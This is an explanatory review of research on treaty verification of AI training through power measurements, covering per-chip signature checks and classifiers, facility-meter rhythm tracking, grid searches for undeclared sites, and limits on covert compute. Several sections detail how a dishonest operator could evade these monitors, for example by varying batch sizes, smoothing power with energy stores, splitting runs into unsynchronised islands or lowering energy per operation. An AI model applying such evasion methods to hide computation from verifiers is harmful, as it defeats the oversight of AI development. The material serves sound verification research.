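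The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the calibration set. The monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training, because such training scored higher than the unthrottled run. The test has to use training that looks as much like the declared work as the operator's hidden training would. A verifier therefore still needs good examples of disguised training to test the check, though not to build it, which removes part of the method's main advantage over a classifier.

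Kimpson also considers using a classifier trained on labelled data to look for training workloads in the reference recordings, but Gargiulo and Kulp's hardened classifier would have rejected all of his legitimate prefill.

### Changes from day to day

Scher and Thiergart did not know how stable a workload's signature would be. In Kimpson's experiment, the signature of decode changed little over five days. The check flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, and each was the first window after the program started. A verifier could ignore the first few seconds of every run, but an operator might then restart its programs often and train during those seconds.

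The check was less consistent on idle windows, flagging 9 per cent of those from the calibration day but only 0.1 per cent of those from the day before. Kimpson's recorder had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to capture properly, and these can appear in the recording as false lower frequencies. Because idle current is small, the false frequencies may have been up to 13 times as large as the real signal in idle recordings. The idle windows used for calibration also largely determined the threshold, so different recording equipment could have given different results.

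A short reference from a single day did much worse. In a rough test, Kimpson built references from ten windows of decode spread over about four minutes. On average, they flagged 29 per cent of decode from other days, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the same run. These references also used a different threshold rule, so the figures exaggerate the problem, but they suggest that inspectors should record on several days. That would mean more visits and more time with access to the operator's code.

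### How much detail a declaration needs

A declaration of "inference" would be too broad for this check. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the check flagged all of it, even though the same model was doing both prefill and decode. He did not need a separate detector for each kind of work, since one forest fitted to decode, prefill and idle together flagged only 1 of the 170 prefill windows. However, Kimpson recorded prefill only once, so those same windows had also been used to fit the forest.

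Scher and Thiergart wondered whether inspectors would need separate recordings for the same model on 16 chips and on 128. Kimpson's experiment cannot answer this because it used one model on one chip. A commercial operator might run dozens of models, with traffic that changes through the day and software updates every few weeks. Each change could require a new recording, and Kimpson did not test how much larger or more expensive the set of recordings would become.

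Adding more declared work may also make the check easier to evade. The forest would have to classify a wider range of signals as normal, which could make hidden training harder to distinguish from declared work.

The detection margin is small even without throttling. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while co-located training, undisguised training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest-scoring window of the unthrottled run was at 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold of 0.629. That threshold depended on two short calibration recordings, one of decode and one of idle. Resampling whole recordings moved it between 0.545 and 0.641, the higher value being what the idle recording alone would have set. At 0.641, the margin would be only 0.017.

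Kimpson did not design any of his disguises to close this gap. He chose them in advance and did not tune them against the check, so his results are little evidence of how it would perform against a white-box adversary who could measure each disguise's score and adjust the disguise accordingly. He also did not test LoRA diluted with inference, the hardest disguise for both earlier classifiers.

### Comparison with labelled classifiers

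Kimpson also fitted several labelled classifiers of the type Gargiulo and Kulp designed. The table compares the classifiers' results on the unthrottled run, which they should flag, and on prefill, which they should not.

| Detector | Hidden training flagged (unthrottled run) | Permitted prefill flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check with prefill in the reference | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier with examples of declared work and training from Kimpson's experiment | 100% | 4% |
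| Classifier fitted to new recordings that follow Gargiulo and Kulp's design | 0.6% | 100% |
| Classifier fitted to Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings | 0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with their disguised training added | 100% | 100% |

The three classifiers that had no examples of Kimpson's declared work each failed in at least one way, and a verifier could not have told from the classifiers which failure to expect. The signature check also flagged all prefill when its reference recordings included none, but inspectors can predict what will cause an alarm because they know which workloads they have recorded.

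In Kimpson's experiment, the classifier with examples did nearly as well as the signature check. Its examples never included the disguise being tested, yet it detected every window of every disguise except jitter, where its detection rate fell to 76 per cent on one run. A version with no disguised training in its examples still detected the whole unthrottled run, but it wrongly flagged 5.3 per cent of decode. Good recordings of the declared work on the monitored chip therefore seem to matter more than the choice between a classifier and a signature check. This supports Scher and Thiergart's original reason for giving inspectors temporary access.

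That classifier gave 98.8 per cent of the calibration windows a score of exactly zero, so the 5 per cent rule also set its threshold at zero. Once the classifier had identified a window as AI work, a single vote for training among its 500 trees was enough to flag it. A small change in the declared work could therefore have produced many more false alarms.

An alarm from a classifier is also more informative than one from the signature check. During undeclared non-AI work, the signature check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time, while the classifier raised no alarms. The check's alarms were correct, since nobody had declared the work, but its score could not distinguish a matrix calculation from a hidden training run. The check also flagged every window of a run that trained a model and discarded each update. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which is a reason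 to investigate and may have an innocent explanation.

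## Detecting training from a data centre's power meter

The classifiers and signature checks described so far use power measurements from one chip at a time. A facility with 10,000 chips would need 10,000 probes, and many data-centre chips have no power cable to clamp a probe around. A state might also refuse to let foreign equipment so close to its hardware, but accept a meter where the electricity enters a rack or the building.

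Kimpson, Baker and Graham studied this case in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, published in October 2026. They expect a rack or facility meter to take about ten readings a second, a million times fewer than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. They simulated all their power recordings, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Their detection rates therefore apply to real data centres only as far as the simulation resembles them.

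### What reaches the building's meter

A meter this slow cannot detect an optimizer update, which lasts only tens of milliseconds, but it can detect the training cadence because the chips in a large run compute at the same time and then exchange gradients at the same time. When the chips' power swings coincide, their total grows in proportion to the number of chips, N, whereas swings at unrelated times partly cancel and their total grows only as √N.

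*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing in grid load at 667 watts per H100. For 100,000 chips, the total swing is 66.7 megawatts if they swing together, but would typically be only about 0.2 megawatts (667 × √100,000 watts) if each swung at its own time. A single chip has no other chips to wait for, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the cadence changed power draw by only about 0.4 per cent on one A100. A facility meter is therefore best suited to detecting the large runs that single-chip experiments cannot reproduce.

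Grid engineers already have to deal with these swings. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (2026), from the US national laboratory PNNL, found that existing grid instruments record slow oscillations well but have trouble with faster ones. ESIG, an association of grid specialists, wants high-resolution meters at the data centres.

People can also misjudge the cause of power oscillations. Vanfretti (2026) analysed oscillations at a data-centre substation on the grid of Dominion Energy, a US power company. They appeared after a nearby line failed and at first looked like grid instability. Longer recordings suggested the cause was a load cycling up and down, which could have been training or something else.

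### A simulated data centre

Kimpson, Baker and Graham took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, a study of grid stability. Each iteration has a high-power phase, when the chips compute, and a low-power phase, when they exchange gradients. Iteration i lasts

Tᵢ = 1 ÷ (f₀ gᵢ (1 + ξᵢ))

seconds. Here f₀ is the run's basic cadence, between 0.5 and 1.5 iterations a second, ξᵢ is a random variation of about 10 per cent, and gᵢ is a slower drift. Power falls by about 30 per cent on average in the low phase. That is probably a cautious figure for the chips themselves, since Choukse and colleagues saw them drop almost to idle power in production.

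The researchers added the drift themselves. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link slows the whole run. Such faults can cut speed by tens of per cent for tens of seconds to hours. In the simulation, each iteration keeps 98 per cent of the previous iteration's drift and adds a small random change, so a slow spell lasts around 50 iterations.

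The grid study had no model of inference, so the researchers built one. It combines a steady load, irregular fluctuations from decode and occasional bursts from prefill. They deliberately made the fluctuations large enough that inference varied more than training at the frequencies of interest. They did not compare the model with a real inference facility. They also gave it no regular rhythm, although Wang and colleagues found that real servers can have one.

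In each simulated facility, one dominant job uses 90 per cent of the AI chips' peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector must classify the dominant job as training or inference.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

A perfectly steady cadence would produce a sharp peak at one frequency, which standard methods find easily. When the cadence drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies and becomes hard to distinguish from background noise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore adapted a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave researchers use to track a faint signal whose frequency drifts.

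The first step is to make a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency as time passes. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures the strength of the fluctuations in 23 frequency bins, each 1/16 of a hertz wide, between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz. It then calculates a contrast for every bin:

L = ln(strength in the bin ÷ median strength of all bins in that frame)

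Dividing by the median prevents a general rise in activity from looking like a rhythm.

The second step is to look for a path through the spectrogram that picks one bin in each frame. The program scores a path by

V = (sum of L along the path − λ × total number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

where λ, the penalty for moving by one bin, is 1. A real cadence drifts slowly and pays little in penalties. In noise, the strongest bin jumps around from frame to frame, so a path that follows it pays a lot.

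If a training run's bin is 7.4 times as strong as the median in every frame, L = 2. If the cadence also moves by ten bins in total, the score is (36 × 2 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. The alarm threshold is about 0.91, and 1 per cent of simulated recordings without a dominant training run score above it. The researchers show an example inference recording that scored 0.73.

There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, too many to check individually. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path that ends in each bin. It can discard the worse paths to that bin because any continuation would add the same amount to every path's score. This finds the best path overall with fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

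### Detection when nobody is hiding

The tracker detected every undisguised run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 hertz, and 96 per cent at the largest drift tested, 1.5 hertz. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs with no drift but only 59 per cent with a drift of 0.1 hertz. An idealized test that used the exact average spectra of both kinds of facility detected every run, so a better detector could improve only slightly on the tracker.

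At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a verifier would get about three false alarms per facility per day, compared with hundreds per chip for the telemetry classifier. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham set each threshold so that it wrongly flagged two of 200 permitted recordings. With so few recordings, the true false-alarm rate could be between about 0.3 and 3.6 per cent, even if the simulation is accurate.

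The range of frequencies may be a bigger problem. The tracker looks for iterations that last 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, but Choukse and colleagues report that drops in power in large jobs can be tens of seconds apart. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses power logs from three real training jobs whose iterations took 10 to 16 seconds. All three have a basic cadence below the tracker's range, though nobody was trying to hide them. A verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but longer frames would make fast changes in cadence harder to follow.

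### The meter a verifier would need

In the simulations, the tracker worked well with a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over a window of τ seconds multiplies a swing at frequency f by

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

When power draw swings at a cadence of 1 hertz, averaging it over a half-second window leaves 64 per cent of the swing. A one-second window removes the swing entirely because it covers a whole cycle, so the high and low parts cancel. Over the full range of cadences, detection fell to 32 per cent with a one-second window and to 33 per cent with one reading a second, the rate at which Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier works.

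A meter that takes two readings a second can properly record only frequencies up to 1 hertz. Faster cadences show up as slower ones (1.2 hertz appears as 0.8), which the tracker can follow just as well. But many meters first filter out frequencies they cannot record properly. A meter with such a filter would need to take about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

Equipment between the chips and the meter can also weaken the signal. In simulations, wiring that removed at least 90 per cent of the power swing around 1.0 to 1.2 hertz reduced detection to between 45 and 63 per cent. Removing half of the swing made almost no difference.

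These requirements are modest. A meter that stored four two-byte readings a second would produce about 0.7 megabytes a day for a whole facility, a tiny fraction of what Gargiulo and Kulp's probe records from one chip. Ordinary billing meters would still need changes because, as Parshall explains, they sample current thousands of times a second but usually save only the total energy used in each 15 minutes.

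### Eight ways to hide the rhythm

Kimpson, Baker and Graham then tested eight general ways to disguise the dominant run. They assumed a white-box adversary, an operator who knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter but cannot tamper with the meter. But they tried each disguise separately, at a few strengths, and did not search for the best combination.

Five of the eight disguises hid nothing from the tracker: small slips in timing, a cadence near the edge of the search range, gentler changes in power, extra power draw in the low-power phase, and mixing the run with other jobs. Slow changes in cadence hid at most 3 per cent of five-minute windows. Random pauses between iterations hid up to 24 per cent, but made training take 2.6 times as long. The same disguises worked far better against the fixed-frequency tests, where random pauses hid up to 88 per cent of windows.

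Only extreme variation in the amount of work per iteration hid a large share of windows from the tracker. One form hid 55 per cent and the strongest hid 73 per cent. The chips never have to wait, so throughput does not fall, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation.

The reason is that varying the work means varying the batch, the amount of data that goes into each update. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, with diminishing returns. The researchers use a standard formula in which the progress from one update is proportional to

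B ÷ (B + B_noise)

where B is the batch size and B_noise measures how much gradients vary between examples. In their experiment B_noise was about 14 units of data. A batch of 8 units therefore achieves 36 per cent of the greatest possible progress from one update, and a batch of 64 achieves 82 per cent. The larger batch takes eight times the computation for 2.3 times the progress.

To measure how much extra compute the disguises require, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million weights on 400 million tokens. The strongest disguise needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, or 81 per cent more after they tuned the training settings. The other form needed 267 per cent more. At 93 per cent, a run that would take a thousand H100s 12 days would take about 23 days, roughly the same delay as a 48 per cent cut in throughput would cause.

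Nobody knows whether the overhead would be similar for models thousands of times larger. For the weaker form of the disguise, the formula gives an overhead of 53 to 184 per cent, depending on B_noise. A state could also look for a schedule with a lower overhead than the few the researchers tried.

A better detector would recover some of the loss. The researchers detected the strongest disguise in 36 per cent of windows when they added up the evidence from all paths, compared with 28 per cent when they used only the best path.

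### Adding up the evidence over a day

A large training run lasts for days, so a verifier who misses it in most five-minute windows may still detect it. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used a sequential test, which lets the verifier check the evidence after every window and stop at any time. Counting alarms would be simpler, but the verifier would have to decide in advance how long to watch.

The verifier starts with 5,000 reference windows of permitted work. For each new window, the test calculates a p-value, which measures how unusual the score V is:

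p = (1 + number of reference windows that score at least as high) ÷ 5,001

It converts this into an e-value,

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

and multiplies the e-values of successive windows together. If the product passes 1,000, the test raises an alarm.

A window that scores higher than everything in the reference gets the smallest possible p-value, 1/5,001, and an e-value of √5,001 ÷ 2, or about 35.4. Two such windows in a row give a product of about 1,250, which is enough to raise an alarm within ten minutes. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has an e-value of 0.71. Two of these between the high-scoring windows would reduce the product to about 625, and raising an alarm would then take more evidence.

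During permitted work the e-values average 1, so their product has no tendency to grow. If the windows are independent, the product, which starts at 1, has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the test raised three false alarms, which fits the intended rate.

Against the weaker form of work variation, the test detected 68 per cent of runs within an hour and all of them within six. Against the strongest form, it detected 44 per cent within an hour, 75 per cent within six and 87 per cent within a day.

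Watching for longer would not have caught most of the missed runs. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the product did not grow on average, so this test would probably never have raised an alarm. Each run kept the same basic cadence and background jobs all day, and the disguise worked much better at some cadences than at others.

### Other loads with the same rhythm

The tracker detects a repeating rhythm, and training is not the only thing that can produce one. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated five loads that train no model:

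- a program that goes through all the steps of training and discards the result;
- a program that computes gradients without updating any weights;
- a non-AI calculation that repeats at a similar rate;
- a power controller that switches up and down;
- inference requests that arrive at regular intervals.

The researchers tested five non-training loads on three classifiers that used more features of the signal than the tracker does. Every classifier labelled all five loads as training in at least 97 per cent of recordings. The test was somewhat biased towards this result, because the researchers made several of the loads by slightly modifying their simulated training. It shows which loads could cause false alarms, but not how often real facilities run such loads.

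Some other loads can resemble training. On a real A100, the researchers measured a power fluctuation at 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's own power management. This should matter less in a large facility, where the controllers of different chips would not be synchronized. Servers that only do prefill, or that process a large batch of stored requests, could be more of a problem because they may repeat the same computations and data transfers in sync.

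A verifier could list the frequencies at which each facility's power draw regularly fluctuates for reasons other than training, and ignore them, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. It would need access to the facility's hardware to make the list, and an operator who knew the list could hide a training run by making its power draw fluctuate at one of those frequencies.

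The tracker also cannot tell a small run that an agreement permits from a large one with the same cadence, and total energy use gives only a loose limit on how much computation took place.

### Power smoothing

An operator could also hide the rhythm by storing energy between the chips and the meter. A battery or bank of capacitors would charge while the chips exchanged gradients and discharge while they computed, so the meter would record a flat load. This would not slow training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the signal, but did not include one in their simulations.

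The energy store might not need to be large. Parshall calculated from the power logs that smoothing the power draw of 16 chips would mean storing and releasing 5 to 12 kilojoules in each iteration, at most 8 per cent of what one commercial capacitor module can hold. Stanford researchers have already built a 10-kilowatt prototype of the smoothing power supply they describe in *EasyRider*.

Honest operators may have to install such equipment anyway. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports that in May 2026 NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, issued its most serious level of alert about AI and other computing loads, partly because of oscillations. Choukse and colleagues give an example of a power company's requirements that would limit fluctuations between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes the training cadence. A facility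 could therefore remove the signal a verifier needs by following its local grid's rules.

Other kinds of smoothing are less complete. Nvidia's GB200 chips can keep their power draw above a set minimum, though this used 10.5 per cent more energy in a simulation by Choukse and colleagues. The minimum can be set no higher than 90 per cent of rated power, and short peaks can reach 110 per cent, so power draw can still swing by up to 20 per cent of rated power. Software such as Firefly takes a moment to start its filler calculations, so power still drops briefly in every iteration. Parshall estimates that with a reaction time of a tenth of a second, about 3 per cent of the rhythm's original signal power would remain.

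The verifier's best way to counter an energy store is to move the meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest placing one between the store and the chips, where the load still swings, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence. This is easy if the store serves a whole building or row of racks. If it sits inside each rack, where Choukse and colleagues think it works best, the verifier needs a meter in every rack and loses much of the convenience of a facility meter.

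### Training that synchronizes rarely

In a newer method called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), the developer divides the chips into groups, or islands, each with its own copy of the model. Each island trains by itself for many iterations before combining its changes with those of the others, so the chips in a run do not all need to exchange gradients in every iteration.

The chips within an island still work in step, so a meter that covers one island should record an ordinary training cadence. Detection is harder when one meter covers many islands that are out of step. The combined power swing of 100 equal islands is about 10 times that of one island if they are out of step, compared with 100 times if they are synchronized. Because the islands' cadences would differ slightly, the tracker would also have to follow many faint lines instead of one strong one.

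Kimpson, Baker and Graham's results exclude runs that abandon synchronized iterations. In a side experiment, they simulated a run with a very irregular cadence, and their three classifiers detected it in 47, 59 and 100 per cent of recordings. Parshall notes that nobody has published power measurements of a DiLoCo run, so it is unknown how well a facility meter would detect one.

Here too, developers might make detection harder without meaning to. Choukse and colleagues urge them to explore less synchronized training to protect the grid, but note that such methods have made models learn less reliably.

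### Finding undeclared sites from the grid

DiLoCo also lets an operator spread a run over many small, undeclared buildings where a verifier would have no meter. Parshall, of the Canary Institute, examined whether the electricity grid could reveal such sites. The smallest site considered has 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. With servers and cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average US households.

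An island with its own electricity meter would be conspicuous because it runs around the clock. Utilities describe this with the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while an island's would be close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. Readings taken every 15 minutes are enough to calculate load factor, and most US commercial meters can already collect them.

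Loads of this size have been found before. In British Columbia, the power company BC Hydro compared the power entering local lines with the amounts on customers' meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The company eventually cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

An operator could instead hide an island behind the meter of a factory or other large customer. Parshall assumes that an island would go unnoticed if the host used at least five times as much power, and counts about 235,000 possible hosts in the US for a 16-chip island. Inspectors would then have to visit hosts at random. If k of M hosts have an island, the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is about

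n = M × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP completed within two years would need about 131 islands, so n is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. By comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Smaller runs are much harder to find because they need fewer islands. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only 13 islands, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to find it. Parshall does not give a figure for 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins. On the same assumptions about chip speed, two islands could complete a run of that size, and the formula gives about 91,000 visits a year. Random inspection therefore looks practical for runs far above the ban's threshold but not for those just over it.

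These counts also assume that every visit to the right building finds the island, and that utilities notice every island that uses more than a fifth of its host's power. A simple check for rises in monthly energy use missed 17 to 26 per cent of such islands. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of visits.

Parshall also tested whether grid instruments could detect the rhythm of training on a small island, by adding power logs from real training jobs to recordings from a university campus. Commercial buildings usually receive power over three wires. When the island drew all its power from one wire, the test detected the rhythm in every hour, both at a single building's meter and on a part of the campus that used about a megawatt. When the island spread its load evenly over all three wires, the rhythm mostly disappeared among the other loads.

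False alarms would prevent a national search of this kind for now. The test's target rate was one false alarm a day per line, or about 6 million a month across 200,000 local power lines in the US. In one two-week period, the test raised 178 false alarms instead of the 14 or so Parshall expected, because the campus's ordinary power use had changed since the calibration week. The sequential test for declared facilities could have the same problem, since its guarantee holds only while permitted work resembles the reference windows.

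The search for undeclared sites also relies on trustworthy readings from the grid and customers' meters. Parshall limits the conclusions to a country monitoring its own territory. In a rival state, the government that might be hiding the chips could also control the power company's records.

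## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

Classifiers and signature checks address what kind of work a chip is doing, but verifying a treaty with limits in FLOP also requires establishing how much computation was done. For example, inspectors could not tell from an alarm in Kimpson's signature check whether the undeclared work belonged to a training run of 10²¹ FLOP, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow, or one of 10²⁵ FLOP, which it would ban.

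Power draw measures an honest operator's computation fairly well, because every operation uses some energy. But a dishonest operator can change how much energy each operation takes, so a power reading then puts only a loose limit on the amount of computation.

### Estimating the size of an honest run

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe a common way to estimate a training run's size without counting its operations directly:

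operations = training time × number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of its peak rate that a chip achieves. Outsiders usually have to guess it, but physical measurements could replace the guess.

A research fellow at the University of Chicago tried this in 2026. The method starts with the energy that the chips used above their idle draw, subtracts the energy spent on things other than arithmetic, and divides the rest by the energy of one operation:

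operations = (E − k₁M − k₂L − k₃t) ÷ e

Here M is the amount of data moved to and from memory, L is the amount sent between chips, and t is the length of the run. The constants k₁, k₂, k₃ and e come from fitting the formula to runs with known operation counts.

The first experiments used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, and needed no term for data sent between chips. The average error on new training programs was 4.5 per cent. The next experiments used two linked V100s, an older data-centre chip, and 88 configurations of language-model training. The median error was 15.1 per cent with all three signals, 12.9 per cent with power alone, and 10.4 per cent with a small neural network that used all the signals. The other two signals added little, which helps a verifier because power is easier to measure from outside than memory or network traffic.

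The conditions were favourable, though. The V100 programs all trained language models, kept the chips at least 80 per cent busy and used 16-bit numbers, so the energy per operation varied little. The readings also came from the chips' own sensors.

The researcher then tried to fool the V100 estimator, using no more than twice the normal chip time. Pausing a run made the monitoring software count it as four smaller ones, which a verifier could correct by adding up everything a chip does. Unusual model shapes and batch sizes were harder to correct for. The most effective of these raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. With that error, a run of 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would appear to be at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

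The neural network was the most accurate estimator on ordinary runs, but also the easiest to fool. One person designed both the estimator and the disguises. None of the disguises changed the number format or the data, although changing these are two of the main ways to alter how much energy an operation takes.

### Energy per operation

Scher and Thiergart thought it unclear how closely power draw follows the number of operations a chip executes, especially when the operator is trying to deceive. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) quantified this uncertainty by calculating how much covert compute (operations beyond the declared work) would be consistent with the power reading.

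Their model of a chip's power draw is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each one takes, and P₀ is the overhead, such as idle draw and cooling. Suppose a meter reads 280 watts and the overhead is 80. The other 200 watts could supply 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule), or 400 trillion at half a picojoule. The meter reading is the same in both cases.

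The energy per operation is roughly the product of four factors:

r = κ × α × C × V²

The number format sets κ, because wider numbers need more circuitry. The data values set α, the share of the circuitry that switches on or off at each step. C is the capacitance, which grows when data has to come from further away in memory, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed is not in the formula, because at a fixed voltage a chip that runs twice as fast does twice as many operations for twice the power. It matters indirectly, since chips need a higher voltage to run at high clock speeds.

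The operator controls all four factors, none of which a power meter measures. To find out how much each matters, Kimpson and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data.

| What the operator changes | Largest change in energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format (8-bit integers to 32-bit numbers) | 13.5 times | Measured |
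| Data values | 1.88 times | Measured |
| Where the data is stored | 1.04 times | Measured |
| Voltage | About 1.5 times | Assumed |

Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 picojoules, for 8-bit integers that were all zero, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit numbers whose bits changed as often as possible.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse had already measured the effect of data values in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*. They changed only the contents of the matrices and found that an A100's power draw varied by up to 38 per cent, while each multiplication took the same time. The V100 and H100 showed similar trends. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes that the cause is bit flips. A circuit uses energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back, so repetitive data takes less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026)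 reports that an A100 in those 2022 experiments drew 67 per cent more power with random values than with fixed ones.

An operator doing useful work can't fill its matrices with zeros, but it may be able to rearrange their values. Gregersen and colleagues point out that reordering the neurons within a layer leaves a model's results unchanged, and they plan to investigate whether this could save power.

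Memory use has little effect in the table because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Decode reuses each number much less, and Kimpson and colleagues expect memory to matter considerably more for such work. The energy per operation of a commercial inference service could therefore vary more than it does in these measurements.

### Voltage and clock speed

Kimpson and colleagues assumed the voltage factor because the computer they used did not let them set the clock speed. They assumed that voltage could move about 10 per cent either way, which changes the energy per operation by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. During their main measurements the clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz, the top of the A100's range.

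Voltage changes fastest near the peak clock speed. *Going green* (2022) found that an A100's voltage stays constant up to 72 per cent of the peak clock speed, or about 1,015 megahertz, and rises above that. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes the same pattern for modern chips in general, with a steep rise near the peak. An operator who slowed the clock could therefore use less energy per operation, declared or hidden, than Kimpson and colleagues measured.

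Running a chip more slowly saves energy only up to a point, because the overhead power draw lasts longer. In *GreenLLM* (2025), prefill on an A100 used the least energy at 950 to 1,050 megahertz, and more at higher or lower speeds.

Slowing the clock does not always slow the work much. In *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang of Nvidia cut the energy H100s used per trained token by up to 28 per cent while losing only 0.4 per cent of throughput. Much of that saving was possible because one group of chips was often waiting for another. The savings were 5 to 12 per cent when the same chips both generated answers and trained on them.

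Sharma and colleagues also built software that adjusts the clock speed during a run. If honest operators adopt it, their energy per operation will change from hour to hour, so a verifier could not treat such changes as suspicious.

### The energy cap and the capacity cap

To calculate how much work an operator could hide, Kimpson and colleagues assume in the verifier's favour that the operator can't tamper with the meter and that the declared work ran. The verifier can't confirm the second assumption with a power meter and would need another method, such as repeating some of the work elsewhere.

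The first limit on hidden work is energy. An honest operator might have run D declared operations in the most energy-hungry way, with the highest plausible overhead, so the verifier has to accept any total up to

r_high × D + O_high

where O is the overhead energy. A cheating operator runs the same declared work as cheaply as possible, keeps the overhead low and adds H hidden operations. Its total is

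r_low × D + r_hidden × H + O_low

The operator avoids an alarm as long as this is no higher than the honest maximum, so

H ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + (O_high − O_low)] ÷ r_hidden

As the amount of declared work grows, so does the uncertainty about its energy use, and more hidden work can fit within that uncertainty. More hidden operations can also fit if each one uses less energy.

It is easier to compare chips and time periods if both kinds of work are shares of what the chip could do. Kimpson and colleagues use the number of operations the chip could perform at its published peak speed, in the declared number format, over the whole period. They call this amount one machine. If declared work takes up a share h of it, the energy cap is

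sh + b

machines, where s is (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden and b is the part that comes from uncertainty about the overhead.

The second limit is time. The declared work occupies the chip for at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h for anything else. If the hidden work uses a number format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one, the capacity cap is

γ(1 − h)

machines. With γ above 1, an operator could hide more than one machine of work.

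Hidden work has to stay within both caps. The energy cap rises as the operator declares more work, while the capacity cap falls, so the operator can hide most where they cross:

h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)

A chip fully occupied by declared work has no time for hidden computation. One declared idle has plenty of time, but its operator could hardly explain a high power reading.

### The limit for an A100

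Kimpson and colleagues calculated this limit for an A100 whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers. They assumed the verifier can confirm the format, which removes the largest of the four factors. For 16-bit work, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation.

To estimate the overhead, the researchers measured the chip's power draw in several idle states, from cold to just after heavy work, and found it ranged from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. They lowered the bottom figure by 5 per cent and raised the top one by 5 per cent to allow for measurement error, which gave an uncertainty of 41.2 watts.

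To measure the energy of hidden work, Kimpson and colleagues ran a fixed amount of declared work in a ten-second period and added increasing amounts of other work. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules for each extra 8-bit operation and 0.77 for each extra 16-bit one. Both figures are lower than the average energy per operation, because the average includes power the chip would have drawn anyway. They used 0.51 and 0.76 in the calculation to allow for statistical error.

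An A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, so γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. The other values are

s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14

b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 picojoules × 312 trillion per second) ≈ 0.26

The two caps are equal at h = (2 − 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2), or about 0.42, where both allow 2 × (1 − 0.42), or 1.16, machines of hidden work.

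Declared work at 42 per cent of capacity is 131 trillion operations a second, and it could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts, a range of 143 watts. Adding the 41 watts of uncertainty about overhead gives 184 watts, enough for 361 trillion hidden 8-bit operations a second. A verifier with only a power meter and a confirmed number format therefore could not rule out hidden work running at more operations a second than the chip's maximum for declared work.

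The limit is this high partly because it assumes that 8-bit programs run twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 8-bit programs that Kimpson and colleagues ran were only 1.25 times as fast. At those speeds the limit would be 0.91 machines, or 0.66 if the hidden work also had to use 16-bit numbers.

The assumption that the declared work ran matters at least as much. If the operator declared work that never ran, it could spend all the energy attributed to that work on hidden work, and use the whole period to run it. The same measurements would then allow two full machines of hidden work, and declaring work equal to about 41 per cent of capacity would be enough to cover them.

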